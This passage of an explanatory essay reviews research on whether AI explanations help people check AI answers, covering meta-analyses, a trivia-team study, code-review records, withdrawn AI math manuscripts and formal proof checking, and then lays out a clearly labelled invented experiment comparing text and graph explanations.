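The researchers expressed each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The table breaks down this second comparison.

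| Experiments | Effects | Average g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| With an explanation | 142 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 228 | −0.21 |
| With the AI's confidence | 101 | −0.12 |
| Without the AI's confidence | 269 | −0.29 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 |

Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give them less attention. The result is weak support for that advice. The experiments with explanations used different tasks, people and AIs from many of those without, so the comparison doesn't isolate the explanation. The averages with and without explanations also have margins of error of about 0.2 each, which leaves room for a modest benefit or a modest harm. (Several of the p-values printed for these rows don't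 match their confidence intervals, so the intervals are the safer guide.)

In an earlier meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues tested more directly whether people do better with an AI's answer and an explanation than with the answer alone. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), the meta-analysis covered only nine papers and found no significant difference.

Both analyses mostly predate chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI with a meta-analysis that updates as new papers appear. AI agents search for papers, select those that qualify and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. As in the earlier analyses, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effects because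 most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but those gains include the effect of the AI's answer. If the AIs that gave explanations were also more accurate, people would have gained more from them even without reading the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where the AI was stronger than the people, and they call the comparison exploratory. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, the AI's answer alone produced most of the improvement.

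The automation also adds some risk of error. When a model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage, it agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reports a positive correlation between explainability and trust, with large variation between studies. This fits the many experiments in which explanations made people like or follow an AI more, but it doesn't show whether the AI deserved that trust.

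### What an average can hide

The overall figure of −0.23 depends heavily on which experiments researchers ran. The AI was better than the people in about two thirds of the effects. If those proportions had been reversed and each group had kept its own average, the overall figure would have been about +0.13, with no change in how people work with AI.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain why average accuracy is a poor guide. People with AI help beat the AI only if the mistakes they correct outnumber the right answers they reject. In the invented results for 100 questions used earlier to illustrate the eight outcomes, people alone were right 55 times, the AI 70 times, and people with the AI 67 times. People with the AI corrected 9 of its mistakes but rejected 12 of its right answers. An explanation that helped them correct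 four more mistakes would have put them ahead of the AI. In seven sets of clinical data, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI leads people to correct it less.

Pooling studies can also hide a real effect when the AI's accuracy differs between them. An explanation that just makes people accept more answers raises their accuracy if the AI is usually right and lowers it if the AI is usually wrong. A meta-analysis that combined both kinds of study could find no average effect on accuracy, even though the explanation made people accept more answers in every study.

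Standardising the scores can make the same practical benefit look smaller in an experiment with a more varied group of participants. A gain of 5 points in accuracy is a g of 0.5 if people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.2 if it is 25. Pooled effects also mix accuracy with speed and the quality of written work, and a gain in one isn't worth the same as a gain in another.

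Explanations can help in some settings. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory experts had a median error rate five times lower when the AI's predictions came with heatmaps than without.

One possible reason for the disappointing average is that participants rarely found out whether they had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions with feedback on the correct answers. People given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31, 148 effects). People given explanations and feedback did somewhat better than that baseline (g = +0.30, 24 effects), though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

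People plausibly learn what a bad explanation looks like by seeing which ones led to wrong answers. But no study in the set varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, and 24 effects from a handful of papers could easily reflect something else about those papers. The two teams used the same data but counted different numbers of effects involving explanations (172 and 142). If the finding holds, it is also a reason for concern about everyday use, where people often never learn whether the answer they accepted was right.

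### Delegation and trust in a quiz tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who did get feedback. Twenty-three experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems, which they knew only by nicknames. Over 24 games, they made two kinds of decision about the AI.

On the opening questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI before seeing what it would say, so they decided whether to delegate to it without the help of explanations. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But 73% of the mutes came later than the best moment, often after the AI had lost the team points.

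On the bonus questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly said nitrogen. One AI used the correct method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen. Choosing the more confident answer would have been a mistake, but anyone who knows that boron and fluorine are elements 5 and 9 can check the explanation.

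| Answer on the bonus questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams therefore did better with AI than either they or their AIs did alone, unlike the average pair in the meta-analyses. The question writers had looked for weaknesses in both AI systems and people, so each side had many of the other's mistakes to correct. The teams also got better at picking the right AI when the two AIs disagreed, from 27% early on to 75% later, although the questions also changed between rounds.

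When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps if people can use it to verify the answer, since they can check a cited clue against the question. Of the 57 features that Gor and colleagues measured, only grounding in evidence was among the best predictors both of whether the AI was right and of whether people chose its answer. People also favored explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

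However, nobody assigned the explanations at random. The systems that cited clues may have given better answers, which experts could recognise without the citation. People who abandon wrong answers more often also aren't necessarily better at telling right from wrong, because the same citations might draw them away from right answers. A researcher who coded recordings of the teams' discussions attributed 55% of revised answers to agreement with an AI, 35% to the players' own knowledge, and only 4.4% to an explanation. Explanations may have influenced players who didn't mention them, but testing this would require an experiment that varied only the citations.

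An AI's agreement can also mislead a team. When one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

### Code review at one company

Workplace records cover long tasks that experts check as part of their job, where a missed error can do real damage. But researchers usually can't choose who gets which explanation, and they don't know how many errors there were to find.

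*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The company reached the target, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes didn't rise.

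| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The flat revert rate does not show that people checked the AI's code just as well. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting a change, and may then fix the fault instead. If reviewers look less closely, some faults will stay in the code for longer, and the revert rate can even fall. He and colleagues say that reverts miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and they take the figures only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

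For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People did more checking overall, but most of the additional code received less checking.

The time records are also hard to interpret. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, but most of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue rather than on verification. The size of the gain in output is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues estimate that a gain of about 1.5-fold can be linked to each developer's own use of AI.

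Other organisations show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, and the rate for changes with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with AI, and to 46% for the rest. Since comments fell for both groups, AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. Neither study shows whether better descriptions of the changes would have helped reviewers, because neither compared changes with and without them.

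### A sign error among 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that a wrong sign broke an argument in one manuscript and that the other two depended on the same construction. As with the false conversion at step 4 of the tile solution, one small error invalidated everything that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

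Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, had errors that somebody found within a day and that OpenAI couldn't repair. This isn't the overall error rate, because nobody knows how many errors were left or how many manuscripts anyone had read closely by then. An experiment with planted errors would show what share of them the checkers caught. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

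### When software checks the proof

OpenAI's warning about errors concerned results without a formal proof, which is a proof written as code that a computer can check. In the language Lean, for example, people or AI systems write a mathematical statement and its proof, and a program checks whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. If a step has the wrong sign, the program rejects the proof. Nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and checking a long proof takes no more human attention than checking a short one.

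A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose someone writes the tile problem in Lean and correctly defines a foot as 12 inches. The program will reject the solution that gives 60 square feet, because 120 inches can't be 12 feet. But if the person defines a foot as 10 inches, the width becomes 6 feet and the length 12 feet, and the program will accept a proof that the area is 72 square feet, which is valid for that definition but not for real feet.

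A theorem's conditions can also contradict each other. Any claim about the area of every bathroom that is both 5 feet wide and 6 feet wide is true, because no such bathroom exists. Such contradictions can be much harder to see in research mathematics. A person also has to check that the proof has no gaps left open with placeholders, that it adds no unusual axioms, and that the formal theorem covers every claim in the manuscript's prose.

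Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the whole proof, but it can still require an expert, because a one-line statement may rest on dozens of definitions. A plain-language version of the statement, with its definitions and a few simple worked cases, would help a reader notice that 72 is the wrong answer for a bathroom of 200 six-inch tiles. A step-by-step account of the proof no longer helps anyone decide whether the proof is valid.

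Readers may still want the argument for its own sake. 金融界 reports that after OpenAI's release, a group of mathematicians that campaigns to protect human mathematics urged colleagues to stop working with the company and return to a science centred on human understanding. Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why the proof works, which a mathematician still needs to know to use the same idea on another problem.

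## Designing a study that measures all three

Zhou and colleagues found that people located more errors with a reasoning graph than with plain text. But nine out of ten of the solutions in the study were wrong, and the graph had colours, a summary and buttons that the text lacked. A new study could avoid both problems and measure calibration, verification time and trust in the same people. The study below and its results are invented, but most of its parts come from real experiments.

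### The user and the decision

The user is an adult renovating a home who asks a chatbot how much tile, paint or concrete to buy. The user then either orders that amount, which wastes money if the answer is wrong, or works it out again, which wastes time if the answer is right. Laypeople are therefore suitable participants, and their task is to judge whether each answer is right.

Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that had found flaws in how people decide with AI help. Only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. In one example, people book flights with an AI's advice and lose 50 cents for each mistake, but nobody tells them how often flights are late. If they follow wrong advice, a researcher can't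 call it over-reliance, because even an ideal participant would have had to guess. The renovation study's instructions state what each verdict earns and that each solution has an even chance of containing an error.

### The problems and their errors

An explanation is useful only for problems that people can't solve in their heads but whose steps they can follow. Two pilot tests can find such problems. In the first, 50 people work without AI, and the researcher keeps the problems that 20% to 60% of them solve, as long as hardly anyone does so within 30 seconds. In the second, another 50 people see single steps from the solutions, and the researcher keeps a problem if at least 90% of them recognise the false step as false. The tile problem is probably too easy to pass the first test, but it would make a good practice item.

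The final set has 80 problems, each with a right and a flawed solution of five to seven steps. The researcher planted the errors in 40 of the flawed solutions, and the other 40 contain natural errors. If the model gets 2% of such problems wrong, the researcher will need about 2,000 solutions to find 40 natural errors. The right and flawed solutions must match in length and tone, or people could tell them apart without checking anything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* took a similar precaution. Its AI combined photographs of used cars with their specifications, and was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so participants couldn't use agreement to judge whether the AI was right.

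For each trial, a program randomly chooses the correct or the flawed solution with equal probability. If there were exactly five of each, people who kept count could guess the last few. An even chance also keeps a format from raising the score just by making people more trusting or more suspicious.

However, an AI that is wrong half the time may make people unusually wary. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar whose participants chose an AI accuracy of 80% for a planned hospital study, because a lower rate might unrealistically bias people against the AI. The drawback is that someone who judges ten answers then sees only about two wrong ones. The renovation study uses an even mix of right and wrong solutions for its main comparison. An extra 100 people per format see errors in only 20% of solutions and know this rate.

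### The same content in both formats

Zhou and colleagues produced all their formats from one tagged version of each solution, and the renovation study does the same. Both formats get the same colours, summary and numbered steps, and neither has buttons. The graph could still contain extra information, because its edges show which earlier results each step uses. The text therefore has to state these links in words, for example "multiply the 5 feet from step 2 by the 12 feet from step 4". Two people then compare the versions to make sure the conversion hasn't corrected, hidden or added an error.

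Three control groups help to explain any difference:

| Group | What people see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The problem alone | How well and how fast people do the work themselves |
| Answer only | The AI's answer | What the answer does without reasons |
| Empty explanation | The answer and text as long as the real steps, but with no calculations | What the mere presence of text does |
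| Text | The answer and numbered steps | The main comparison |
| Graph | The answer and the same steps as a graph | The main comparison |

The people without AI have no AI answer to judge, so the researcher compares their answers with the AI's afterwards. A match counts as accepting the AI's answer, and a mismatch counts as rejecting it. This shows how well people could check the AI by redoing the sum.

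Each person sees only one format, because habits and confidence can carry over from one format to the next. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the average gap between people's confidence and the AI's fell from 7.9 to 3.0 after they saw its advice. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), such a shift can persist after people stop using the AI, and feedback only partly reduces it. People in the renovation study are therefore never told how confident the AI is.

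### What happens on each trial

1. The problem appears, and the person has 30 seconds to enter an answer or choose "I don't know yet".
2. The AI's answer and explanation appear together, and the clock starts.
3. The person marks the AI's answer as right or wrong, and the clock stops.
4. The person answers "How likely is it that the AI's answer is right?" on a scale from 0% to 100%.
5. The person answers "If there is an error, which step would you suspect first?"

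People can't go back to an earlier question, and they don't learn whether they were right. Everyone who sees steps answers the fifth question, even after accepting the solution, so the researcher can calculate error localisation over all flawed solutions. After ten trials, participants rate their trust in the AI and how mentally demanding the task was. These two ratings come in random order because the order can affect the answers. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who predicted effort before time estimated that tasks would take them longer on their own than people who predicted time first.

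#### Questions that change behaviour

The opening question shows whether a person had already made the AI's mistake, but it may also make them less open to the AI's answer. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries had the most influence when people saw them first, and often changed nothing when people had already read other reviews. In a small study by Cohen and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Apparently, each additional point on a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance of switching to 37%. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this question order with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom saw the AI's findings only after making a provisional diagnosis. In the renovation study, a random half of participants skip the opening question, to show whether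 it changes the verdicts.

Asking people about their confidence can also affect their performance. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews experiments in which people solved visual puzzles with or without rating their confidence after each one. In one experiment with older adults, giving ratings improved the performance of those who were confident in their reasoning and worsened the performance of those who weren't. The wording may be partly responsible. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019), even an irrelevant rating affected performance if it contained the word "confident", and rephrasing the question removed the effect. The fourth question therefore uses "how likely". Simple visual judgements seem less sensitive to confidence ratings, according to *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, but checking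 a calculation is more like solving the puzzles.

The question about the faulty step can't affect the verdict that came before it, but people who have answered it learn to read step by step from the second trial on. A random quarter of participants therefore don't get the last two questions. If they give fewer correct verdicts than the others, the questions have made the others check better, and ordinary users will probably do worse than the main results suggest.

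Built-in reading checks would interfere even more. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people had to select the features the AI had highlighted before making their final decision. This makes sense in a study of how people use advice they have read, but if the study is about whether they read it at all, the check would change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure.

### Payment, training and exclusions

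*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews how researchers paid crowd workers in 97 papers on human decisions with AI. Bonuses appear in 52 of the papers, but the researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. Only five papers discuss how the researchers described the payment to participants, and eight don't mention payment at all. Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers start from the behaviour they want the payment to encourage.

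Participants in the renovation study get $5 for about 25 minutes, plus three bonuses:

- **Verdict**: 20 cents for each correct verdict, whether the AI was right or wrong.
- **Likelihood**: up to 10 cents per trial, under a scoring rule that rewards honest reports.
- **Faulty step**: 10 cents for naming the false step in a flawed solution, whatever the verdict was.

If the third bonus were open only to people who rejected a solution, it would encourage them to reject more solutions. Suppose someone thinks a solution has an even chance of being wrong, and is sure they could name the false step if there is one. Accepting and rejecting the solution would each earn them 10 cents on average, but with this restriction on the bonus, rejecting it would earn them 15.

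Hullman and colleagues advise researchers to score decisions by the same rule that determines the bonus. The main outcome here is the share of correct verdicts, so each correct verdict earns the same bonus. A real renovator may lose far more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. The researcher can later use the stated likelihoods to work out which answers people would accept if an error cost more.

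Larger bonuses don't guarantee better checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance with a larger bonus, but in *Raising the Stakes*, when the AI was wrong, people with more at stake tended to defer to it more often.

In training, participants first read the instructions and answer questions about the bonuses and the error rate, with a second attempt if they fail. Only those who pass are randomly assigned to a group. They then practise on one correct and one flawed solution in their group's format, with feedback. They get no feedback after practice because it would teach them what kinds of error to expect.

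The analysis excludes no one for answering quickly. Zhou and colleagues excluded people who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per question, cutoffs they chose after plotting the times. Very short times may come from random clicking, but they may also be an effect of the format. If a neat graph persuades people to accept answers at a glance, excluding the fastest people would hide the graph's main fault.

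People who quit can bias the results in the same way. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, 64 people began and 51 finished. If more people gave up on the graph than on the text, those who stayed in the graph group might be unusually good with diagrams. The researcher should report how many people left each group and include the trials those people completed.

Online participants can also paste a problem into another chatbot. The program records when they leave the window, and the researcher repeats the analysis without the trials in which they left. A smaller group, supervised as in Zhou and colleagues' classroom sessions, would show whether using another chatbot changes the results much.

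### Outcomes and statistical model

With six unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, a researcher has a 26% chance of at least one false positive. In the renovation study, the researcher therefore registers one main outcome in advance: the difference between the share of correct verdicts with the graph and the share with the text. If the share is higher with the graph, the researcher also tests whether people take at most 15 seconds longer per answer with it. The secondary outcomes are confidence, error localisation, trust and mental effort, and the researcher reports all of them.

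The 15-second limit is based on how much time it is worth spending to prevent one wrong verdict. If the graph prevents 7 wrong verdicts per 100 answers, 15 extra seconds per answer comes to about three and a half minutes for each wrong verdict prevented. That is a reasonable amount of time for someone about to order building materials.

Some people are better checkers than others, and some errors are easier to find. A suitable model for the chance p of a correct verdict is

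log[p / (1 − p)] = a + (b + g) × graph + u + w.

Here "graph" is 1 for the graph and 0 for the text, and b is the average effect of the graph. The term u is the person's general skill, w is how easy the problem is, and g is how much more or less than average the graph helps with that problem. The model treats u, w and g as random draws from bell curves. A rise from 60% to 67% corresponds to a b of about 0.30.

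Without w and g, a thousand judgements of the same five problems would count in the model as strong evidence about problems in general. Zhou and colleagues averaged each person's results and compared the groups with rank tests, which don't account for differences between problems. *Raising the Stakes* included effects for both participants and items.

A second model predicts whether people accept an answer, based on the format and whether the answer is right. It shows whether the graph helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them more likely to accept or reject answers in general.

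### How many people the study needs

Suppose the text leads to 60% correct verdicts, about as in Palod and colleagues' best conditions, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 67%. If all judgements were independent, each format would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.07² ≈ 738 judgements.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for a false positive, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

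Ten judgements by one person contain less information than ten by different people. If the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.1, the researcher has to multiply the total by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. That makes about 1,400 judgements, or 141 people, per format.

This still assumes that the graph helps equally with every problem. Suppose its benefit averages 7 points but has a standard deviation of 10 points across problems, so that it does harm on about a quarter of them. The number of people then depends heavily on the number of problems:

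| Different problems in the study | People needed per format |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | About 700 |
| 40 | About 235 |
| 80 | About 175 |

With only ten problems, the average benefit depends too much on which ones the researcher happened to choose, and recruiting more people doesn't help. A study with 80 problems needs about 60 fewer people per format than one with 40.

The renovation study has 180 people for each of the two formats and 100 in each of the three control groups. With the 200 people who see fewer errors, the total is 860. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited about 309 people on average. Paying all 860 people would cost roughly $6,000 before platform fees.

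The correlation of 0.1 and the standard deviation of 10 points are guesses, which a pilot can improve. Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating a study before running it. The researcher can generate artificial data with a 7-point benefit a thousand times, run the planned analysis on each set, and count how often it detects the benefit. Repeating this with data that contain no benefit shows how often the analysis detects one by mistake.

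### Reading the results

Suppose the main study produces these results:

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | False step named | Average stated likelihood that the AI is right | Seconds | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 11% | 67% | – | – | 150 | – |
| Answer only | 62% | 54% | 54% | – | 59% | 25 | 4.2 |
| Empty explanation | 68% | 60% | 54% | – | 65% | 28 | 4.4 |
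| Text | 74% | 54% | 60% | 51% | 66% | 62 | 4.9 |
| Graph | 76% | 42% | 67% | 64% | 60% | 60 | 4.6 |

The graph raises correct verdicts by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 5. Almost all of the gain comes from wrong answers, which people accept 12 points less often. They accept slightly more of the right answers and name the false step more often, so they haven't just become more suspicious. People take 2 seconds less with the graph than with the text, with a margin of error of about 8 seconds, so the graph easily meets the 15-second limit.

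The empty explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by 6 points each, which accounts for half of the text's 12-point gain on right answers. The real steps reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points compared with the empty explanation.

Trust was higher with the text than with the graph, so a company that cared most about its trust score would choose the text. But people with the graph judged the AI's accuracy better. On average, they gave its answers a 60% chance of being right, compared with 66% among people with the text, and the answers were actually right 50% of the time.

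People without AI did as well as people with the graph, but took two and a half times as long and made different mistakes. They got many problems wrong, so they would have rejected more than half of the AI's right answers. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, the share of correct verdicts would be 47% without AI, 73% with the text and 75% with the graph, compared with 95% for accepting every answer. But people may become less suspicious when errors are rare, so the study includes groups for whom the AI is wrong 20% of the time.

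#### When the outcomes conflict

The graph might instead lower acceptance of right answers from 74% to 62% and of wrong answers from 54% to 42%. People would be more cautious, but 60% of their verdicts would be correct, as before, even if they named more of the false steps. The graph could still suit a user for whom a wrong order is very expensive, or one who has to repair the solution afterwards.

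If the graph raised correct verdicts by 7 points but made each check 20 seconds longer, it would fail the time test. Users would spend nearly five extra minutes checking for each wrong verdict prevented. The researcher should report that figure, because a user may accept the extra time when ordering marble but not when buying a tin of paint.

An average benefit of 7 points could be the average of 12 points on problems with planted errors and 2 points on problems with natural ones. The 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it would be only weak evidence of a real difference. But the figure for natural errors is the better estimate of what users would gain, and 2 points might not justify a new interface.

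### Repeated use

A single session can't show what happens after a month. People may study a graph carefully because it is new and later stop looking at it. They may also get better at reading graphs, in which case a short study would underestimate the benefit. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

The researcher could invite the 360 people in the two main groups back for three more weekly sessions with new problems. A random half would learn after each session which answers had been wrong. The error rate would fall to 10% in the third session, to test whether people still check when errors become rare, and return to 50% in the fourth. If a fifth of the remaining people dropped out before each new session, about 184 would complete all four, which is enough to detect a large change in the graph's benefit but not a small one.

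### Experts and crowd workers

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers as participants, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for the renovation study, since ordinary people buy tiles, but they would be a poor substitute for structural engineers, who know which results look implausible and have professional reasons to be careful.

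Experts are hard to recruit, and giving each one more work only partly helps. Increasing the judgements per person from 10 to 40, with the same correlation of 0.1, reduces the number of people needed per format only from 141 to 91. If each expert instead judged 20 solutions in each format, on different problems, about 34 experts would be enough for the whole comparison, because comparing each person with themselves would largely cancel out differences in skill. These figures leave out differences between problems. This design risks carry-over between formats, which the researcher can reduce by randomising their order and separating them by a week.

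### Simulated participants

Asking laypeople to play the experts is a poor solution. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could play job applicants in a study of hiring software, but warn that hiring managers would be harder to imitate.

Language models can take part in even greater numbers, and they can help prepare a study by pointing out ambiguous problems, finding unintended errors in the "right" solutions, and testing whether the program records everything correctly. They are much less suitable for estimating the graph's benefit. A strong model can solve the renovation problems immediately, so it can't stand in for someone who can follow the steps but not produce them. Its processing time is also no measure of how long a person needs, and it may process a diagram quite differently from a person. A researcher who wants to use simulated participants for more than preparation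 should first show that they reproduce the differences between formats found in a finished study with people, and then test them on formats that weren't in that study.

### Towards a common standard

Results would be easier to compare if researchers used the same designs. In spring 2025, 20 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to develop reusable experiments for explainable AI. In the seminar report, Stumpf and colleagues say the field has few replications and little agreement on terms. One participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating such systems in 160 publications.

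The seminar's most detailed plan for decision support is set in intensive care. Nurses decide which patient should get a free bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. One group sees only the ranking, and two others each also see a different kind of explanation. The researchers would report results separately for right and wrong rankings, and measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by what the nurses do. The plan resembles the renovation study, but it has no group with an empty explanation and doesn't list decision time as a measure, though time surely matters in intensive care. It also doesn't specify how many decisions each nurse makes.

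A standard can allow different tasks, since nurses and home renovators need different problems and a fixed error rate would suit some questions better than others. Reporting is easier to standardise. Every study could publish its materials and anonymised judgements, the share of wrong answers and whether participants knew that share, separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, the full distribution of times, all exclusions, and the exact payment rules. Kaur and colleagues provide a template and a public collection for the payment rules.

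Researchers could also share a set of problems with known errors and include about ten in each new study. If people in one laboratory found 70% of those errors with plain text and people in another found 50%, a difference in results between the laboratories' new formats might come from the participants. Part of the set would have to stay private so that developers couldn't tune their explanations to it.
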